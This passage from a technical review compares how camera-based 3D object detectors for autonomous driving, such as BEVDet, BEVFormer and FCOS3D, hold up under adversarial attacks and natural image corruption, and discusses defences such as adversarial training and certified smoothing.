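The attack on BEVFormer worked better when the optimisation backpropagated through the stored BEV grids than when it didn't, even though the earlier images contained the adversarial cone in both cases. An attacker who accounts for BEVFormer's memory can therefore exploit it. If Zhu and colleagues didn't backpropagate through the grids when optimising their sequence patches, their results may overstate how well the memory protects BEVFormer.

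## Which design choices account for the differences

Zhu and colleagues found BEV detectors more vulnerable to adversarial noise, while Xie and colleagues found them more robust when an attack targets box positions. These two well-known findings seem to contradict each other, partly because of how the label "BEV" is used.

### Two definitions of BEV

Zhu and colleagues reserve "BEV" for detectors with an explicit grid, whereas Xie and colleagues also count DETR3D and PETR, which process all the cameras jointly. The table sorts the scores from Xie and colleagues by each definition. It gives average mAP under pixel attacks for all the versions that use only the current frame:

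| Definition of BEV | Attack | BEV | Not BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint processing (11 versions against 2) | Class | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Joint processing | Position | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Explicit grid (7 versions against 6) | Class | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Explicit grid | Position | 10.3 | 9.7 |

Under class attacks, BEV detectors trail non-BEV detectors by about 3 points, whether BEV is defined as joint processing or as the use of a grid. Under position attacks, they lead by 4.7 points with the joint-processing definition but by only 0.6 with the grid definition, which counts DETR3D and PETR as non-BEV.

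The label doesn't fully explain the conflict, though. For their main comparison, Xie and colleagues chose BEVDet, BEVDepth, FCOS3D and PGD-Det, which have similar clean scores and the same ResNet-101 backbone. These four fall into the same groups under both definitions, yet FCOS3D beats BEVDet and BEVDepth under Zhu and colleagues' noise and loses to them under the position attack.

The attack loss probably explains this. When Xie and colleagues attack class labels instead, FCOS3D is ahead again. All four detectors are convolutional, so the comparison does not apply to transformers.

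### Depth supervision

BEVDet and BEVDepth are close to a controlled comparison because, according to Xie and colleagues, they differ only in the depth module. In BEVDepth, that module includes the lidar-based loss, the calibration input and the refinement step. The table gives mAP, then NDS. The averages cover pixel and patch attacks on object classes and positions.

| Test | BEVDet | BEVDepth |
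|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, average, ResNet-50 | 6.3 / 10.7 | 9.2 / 14.9 |
| Xie and colleagues, average, ResNet-101 | 7.5 / 12.7 | 10.1 / 15.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, PGD, budget 0.1 | 17.2 / 26.2 | 21.0 / 29.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, PGD, budget 1 | 3.3 / 6.8 | 3.7 / 7.0 |

Xie and colleagues report that accurate depth makes BEVDepth 39.6% more robust, measured as the relative gain in NDS with a ResNet-50. The gain shrinks to 21% with a ResNet-101. In the other study, BEVDepth leads by 4.0 points of mAP on clean images, 3.8 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.4 at a budget of 1.

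These results are compatible if better depth helps against weak attacks but not strong ones. The averages in the first two rows include many short PGD runs, which leave most of the budget unused.

The benefit also varies with the attack. Compared with a random pattern, the universal patch trained on FCOS3D reduces BEVDepth's mAP by 41% and BEVDet's by 47%. With the patch trained on PGD-Det, BEVDepth loses more than BEVDet, 53% against 38%. Xie and colleagues describe a consistent gain from PGD-Det's better depth estimates compared with FCOS3D, but when patches target class labels, PGD-Det has the lower NDS, 11.3 against 12.3.

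Depth supervision helps more clearly against natural corruption. In RoboBEV, Xie and colleagues found that under corruption BEVDet-R50 keeps 51.8% of its NDS on average and BEVDepth-R50 keeps 56.8%. The largest gain is in the dark, from 29% to 43%, and there is no gain when cameras fail. PETR-R50, which has the same backbone and also started without FCOS3D's weights, keeps 61.3%. Better depth estimation therefore closes about half of the gap between BEVDet and PETR in this comparison, and PETR's larger input images may account for some of the rest.

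### Image size

Zhu and colleagues retrained BEVDet and BEVDepth on images with four times as many pixels and repeated the PGD attack. They published only NDS for this test:

| Detector | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 37.2 | 26.2 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| BEVDet, larger images | 41.0 | 26.7 | 15.0 | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| BEVDepth | 40.4 | 29.8 | 12.7 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
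| BEVDepth, larger images | 43.9 | 31.2 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| FCOS3D | 37.7 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 19.1 | 6.4 |

At a budget of 1, the larger images close about a third of the gap between BEVDet and FCOS3D. At a budget of 0.1, they add only half a point of NDS under attack, compared with 3.8 points on clean images, so the share of NDS that BEVDet keeps falls from 70% to 65%.

Image size therefore explains at best part of FCOS3D's lead, though it isn't fully ruled out because FCOS3D's input still has twice as many pixels as the enlarged input. Without mAP, it is also unclear how many more objects the retrained detectors find at the higher budgets, where the error terms can make up most of the NDS.

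### The backbone

BEVDet also gives the best test of attention in the backbone, because Xie and colleagues attacked it with both a ResNet-50 and a Swin-Tiny. The two backbones have roughly 24 and 28 million parameters. Averaged over all the white-box attacks, NDS is 10.7 with either one, and mAP differs by 0.01 points. The individual attacks differ more, as these mAP values show:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-Tiny | ResNet-101 |
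|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, class | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Pixels, position | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Patches, class | 4.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Patches, position | 11.1 | 11.9 | 10.9 |

Swin does worse when pixel noise targets positions but better against patches, and the near-tie comes from averaging these opposite effects. A difference of 2 points may also be unreliable on such a small subset of nuScenes.

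The last column shows exceptions to another of Xie and colleagues' findings, that a larger backbone consistently improves robustness. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 helps BEVDet against pixel noise but makes no difference against patches, and the pattern is much the same for BEVDepth. When BEVFormer uses earlier frames, the larger version is less robust, averaging 8.5 mAP compared with 10.1 for the smaller one.

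The backbones differ more under natural corruption. In RoboBEV, BEVerse with a Swin-Tiny backbone keeps 13% of its NDS in the dark, about the same as BEVDet with Swin-Tiny. This supports Xie and colleagues' conclusion that Swin performs poorly when lighting changes, although both detectors also depend on predicted depth.

VoVNet and ResNet have different weaknesses. PolarFormer and SRCN3D, which also gathers evidence with a set of object queries, both come in versions with either backbone. The table gives the percentage of clean NDS that each version keeps:

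| Detector and backbone | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 | 50 | 70 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 54 | 51 |
| SRCN3D, ResNet-101 | 45 | 61 |
| SRCN3D, VoVNet | 59 | 51 |

To look for the cause, Xie and colleagues computed the Gram matrix of the backbone's features, which measures how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together. Snow changed this matrix more in ResNet (a relative error of 11.47) than in VoVNet (4.17), while motion blur changed it more in VoVNet (5.43) than in ResNet (2.10). The corruptions therefore disturb the image features before the detector lifts them to 3D.

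PETR also keeps more of its NDS in snow with VoVNet than with a ResNet-50, but less under motion blur. Differences between a VoVNet-based PETR and a ResNet-based DETR3D can therefore come from the backbone as much as from how each detector uses attention.

### Class-balanced training

Cars and pedestrians far outnumber motorcycles and construction vehicles in nuScenes. Class-balanced grouping and sampling (CBGS) makes up for this by showing the network samples with rare classes more often. Xie and colleagues attacked two versions of DETR3D, one trained with CBGS and one without. CBGS raised the average NDS under their white-box attacks from 17.6 to 19.5, or 11%, but the average mAP only from 10.8 to 11.3. Under pixel attacks on class labels, CBGS lowered mAP from 8.0 to 7.7.

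Xie and colleagues contrast the robustness gain from class-balanced resampling with earlier work on image classification, in which resampling barely affected robustness. The gain doesn't extend to natural corruption. In RoboBEV, DETR3D keeps 70.0% of its NDS with class-balanced training and 70.8% without it.

All the BEVDet and BEVDepth models in the attack study used CBGS, whereas FCOS3D and PGD-Det did not. If CBGS improves robustness, it can't explain why BEVDet trails FCOS3D under class attacks, because BEVDet would have scored even lower without it. It could, however, have contributed to BEVDet's lead under position attacks.

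### Clean and attacked earlier frames

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of earlier frames by leaving the earlier frame clean for BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D (BEVDepth with an earlier frame added) but attacking every frame for BEVFormer. The table gives mAP, then NDS. The attacked scores are averages over all the white-box attacks.

| Detector | Clean, current frame only | Clean, with earlier frames | Attacked, current frame only | Attacked, with earlier frames |
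|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet-R50 | 29.9 / 37.7 | 32.2 / 45.7 | 6.3 / 10.7 | 7.7 / 15.9 |
| BEVDepth-R50 | 33.3 / 40.6 | 36.1 / 48.4 | 9.2 / 14.9 | 12.1 / 21.4 |
| BEVFormer-Base | 34.6 / 41.3 | 41.7 / 51.8 | 8.3 / 15.9 | 8.5 / 14.5 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that clean earlier frames significantly reduce the effect of an attack. For BEVDet, however, a clean earlier frame adds less NDS under attack (5.2 points) than without an attack (8.0 points). Only 0.7 of the 5.2 points come from higher mAP. The rest come from the error terms, and comparing frames mainly improves velocity estimates. The evidence that clean earlier frames help a detector find attacked objects is stronger for BEVDepth, whose mAP rises by 2.9 points under attack.

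For BEVFormer-Base, earlier frames are worth 10.5 points of NDS on clean images. When the attacker perturbs every frame, they cost 1.4 points.

Xie and colleagues attribute this loss to errors that accumulate in the stored grid. They measured how far BEVFormer's grid features under attack differ from those on clean images:

| Attack | Frame 1 | Frame 3 | Frame 5 | Frame 7 | Frame 9 | Frame 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
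| Every frame | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Frame 11 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The error more than doubles by the third frame and then levels off. At frame 11 it is lower with clean history (0.16) than with attacked history (0.22), which supports the claim that clean frames help. But the error is even lower in frame 1, when BEVFormer has no history. Because the images differ from frame to frame, this comparison can't settle whether clean history is better than none.

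A printed object is likely to appear in earlier frames too. Cui and colleagues point out that an object that stays in the scene also affects the evidence the detector has accumulated from those frames. Patches that stay the same over a whole sequence approximate this. When Zhu and colleagues used such patches at a size of 5%, BEVDet4D scored 17.5 NDS and BEVDet 12.7, while BEVFormer scored 35.0 with earlier frames and 30.3 without. Earlier frames therefore add nearly 5 points even when they contain the patch, though BEVDet4D gains more from them on clean images.

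Using earlier frames has mixed effects under natural corruption. In RoboBEV, it raises BEVFormer-Base's average NDS under corruption from 28.6 to 31.3, but the model keeps only 60% of its clean NDS, compared with 69% without earlier frames. Combining short and long histories helps SOLOFusion, which keeps 71% of its NDS under camera crash with both and about 65% with either alone.

PETRv2 keeps 86% of its NDS under RoboBEV's corruptions, compared with 65% for the VoVNet-based PETR, possibly because the earlier frame it uses was not corrupted. RoboBEV altered the images from annotated frames, which are half a second apart. PETRv2's earlier images were taken about 1.25 seconds before the current ones, so they would normally fall between two annotated frames and stay clean.

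### Differences in training

No experiment isolates the effect of the training settings in the pixel-noise study. These are the settings that Zhu and colleagues list:

| | FCOS3D | BEVDet and BEVDepth | DETR3D and BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 16 | 64 | 8 |
| Epochs | 12 | 24 | 24 |
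| Changes to training data | Flips | Resizing, rotation and flips of images; rotation, scaling and flips in 3D | Brightness and colour |

FCOS3D processes each camera separately, unlike the other four detectors, and also differs from them in optimiser, learning rate and training time. Any of these differences could contribute to its lead under PGD. Colour augmentation can't explain that lead, because FCOS3D was trained without it and still beat the two detectors that used it. It may still help explain DETR3D's lead under Gaussian noise and fixed patches.

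Initialisation is another difference. DETR3D and BEVFormer normally start from FCOS3D's weights, but BEVDet does not. To test the effect, Xie and colleagues trained a BEVDet-R101 from those weights. Its clean NDS fell from 38.8 to 37.8, while the share that it kept under corruption rose from 53.1% to 56.4%:

| Corruption | Share of NDS kept, ordinary start | Share kept, FCOS3D's weights |
|---|---|---|
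| Bright | 66% | 69% |
| Dark | 29% | 37% |
| Fog | 64% | 55% |
| Snow | 21% | 25% |
| Motion blur | 58% | 69% |
| Colour quantisation | 66% | 80% |
| Camera crash | 68% | 65% |
| Frame lost | 53% | 52% |

Initializing BEVDet with FCOS3D's weights raises its average NDS under corruption by only 0.7 points, to 21.3, while DETR3D averages 29.9. The weights evidently explain little of DETR3D's lead over BEVDet in RoboBEV. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to an advantage of designs without depth estimation, although the two groups also differ in image size and attention. They tested only natural corruption, so FCOS3D's weights could still matter more under gradient attacks.

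Training on the corruptions themselves has a much larger effect. The table compares five detectors trained with and without RoboBEV's corruptions:

| Detector | Clean NDS, ordinary training | Clean NDS, corrupted training images | Average NDS under corruption, ordinary training | Average NDS under corruption, corrupted training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 35.0 | 33.3 | 20.5 | 27.3 |
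| DETR3D | 42.2 | 42.5 | 29.9 | 36.2 |
| PETR | 45.5 | 42.6 | 29.6 | 36.4 |
| PETRv2 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 51.7 | 31.3 | 38.4 |

BEVDet, DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer all gain between 6 and 7 points, but PETR loses 2.9 points on clean images and BEVDet loses 1.7. The other two have no notable loss. DETR3D's lead over BEVDet under corruption hardly changes, from 9.4 points before to 8.9 after. These two detectors then keep similar shares of their clean scores partly because BEVDet's clean score falls.

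Xie and colleagues also replaced BEVDet's backbone with CLIP, a network trained on a very large collection of images and captions. They tried three ways of training it, each with and without corrupted images:

| Backbone | Clean NDS | Share kept | Clean NDS, corrupted training images | Share kept, corrupted training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.0 | 58.5% | 33.3 | 82.1% |
| CLIP, frozen | 22.2 | 52.6% | 20.9 | 71.7% |
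| CLIP, trained together with the rest | 36.1 | 59.1% | 34.3 | 80.8% |
| CLIP, frozen at first, then trained | 37.1 | 61.2% | 36.7 | 84.3% |

Frozen CLIP features work poorly for 3D detection. CLIP improves both clean accuracy and robustness if the rest of the detector first adapts to the frozen backbone and the whole network is then trained together. With CLIP trained this way, adding corrupted training images lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points instead of 1.7. But the backbone raises the share of clean accuracy kept under corruption by only 2 to 3 percentage points, while corrupted training images raise it by about 23.

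### Transformers and convolutional networks in image classification

Before anyone attacked these 3D detectors, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared transformers with convolutional networks in image classification in *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?*. They found that convolutional networks could match transformers under adversarial attack if they adopted the transformers' training methods. Transformers kept an advantage on images unlike the training data, which the team attributed mainly to attention.

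Zhu and colleagues describe their results as consistent with this. However, the models in the classification study had attention in the backbone, while DETR3D and BEVFormer have it only in later stages.

Comparing BEVDet's Swin-Tiny and ResNet-50 versions gives a closer parallel to the classification study. The two versions are about equally robust to attacks on average, as in classification. Under natural corruption, the Swin-Tiny version keeps a smaller share of its NDS, the opposite of the classification result. The later-stage and backbone comparisons therefore both match the classification study on attacks but differ from each other on natural corruption.

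### Defences and how to test them

The standard defence is adversarial training, which tries to minimise the loss on the worst perturbed images instead of the clean ones:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\max_k|r_k|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+r,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. Approximating the inner maximum with ten-step PGD takes ten extra gradient computations for each training step, which is a lot of computation for a network that processes six images at a time. *SABER* used PGD examples for only a tenth of the data when fine-tuning BEVDet. The defended detector still lost a lot of accuracy to adversarial objects in the scene, even though they had been optimised on the undefended version.

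This matters because an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it. Let L_D be the loss of the defended detector and r_U a perturbation optimised on the undefended one. If r_U lies within the permitted range, then

$$L_D(x+r_U) \;\le\; \max_r L_D(x+r)$$

so a test with old perturbations can only underestimate the damage. If a defence fails such a test, as in *SABER*, it would also fail against an adapted attack. If it passes, as the BEVFormer-Base that Lyu and colleagues retrained did against their camouflage, the result says little about new attacks.

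The defence by Zhuo and colleagues, which uses the previous grid, would also need to withstand an attack adapted to it. They gave PGD enough steps to use the whole budget, for example 15 steps of size 1 at a budget of 4, but more steps don't help an attacker whose gradients bypass the defence.

*DiffPAD* (2024), which concerns patches on ordinary images, reports similar problems. Adaptive attacks have defeated some earlier defences, and networks trained against particular patches usually generalise poorly to new ones. Defences that clean images with a generative model tend to assume small changes spread over the whole image, so they are less suited to patches.

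Certified defences avoid the contest with attackers by proving a limit on what any perturbation can do. *Detection as Regression* (2020) proposed median smoothing for 2D object detection. The detector runs on many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the median of each box coordinate becomes the output. If a perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most ρ, the new median must lie between these two percentiles of the original distribution:

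$$\Phi(-\rho/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(\rho/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ equal to σ, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles.

This guarantee is hard to use for six cameras. Changing each of 26 million pixel values by 1 gives a perturbation of length √26,000,000, or about 5,100. With a noise level of 25, the ratio of perturbation length to noise level, ρ/σ, is about 200. The two percentiles are then practically 0 and 100, so the guarantee gives no useful bound. Even BEVDet's smaller images, with about 3.2 million values, give a ratio of 72. More noise would lower the ratio, but the detector also has to work on the noisy copies, and BEVDet lost most of its mAP to random Gaussian noise in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

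Robustness is easier to certify against changes with few parameters, such as a rotation, because there are far fewer possibilities to cover. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies robustness to such changes for systems that combine several sensors.
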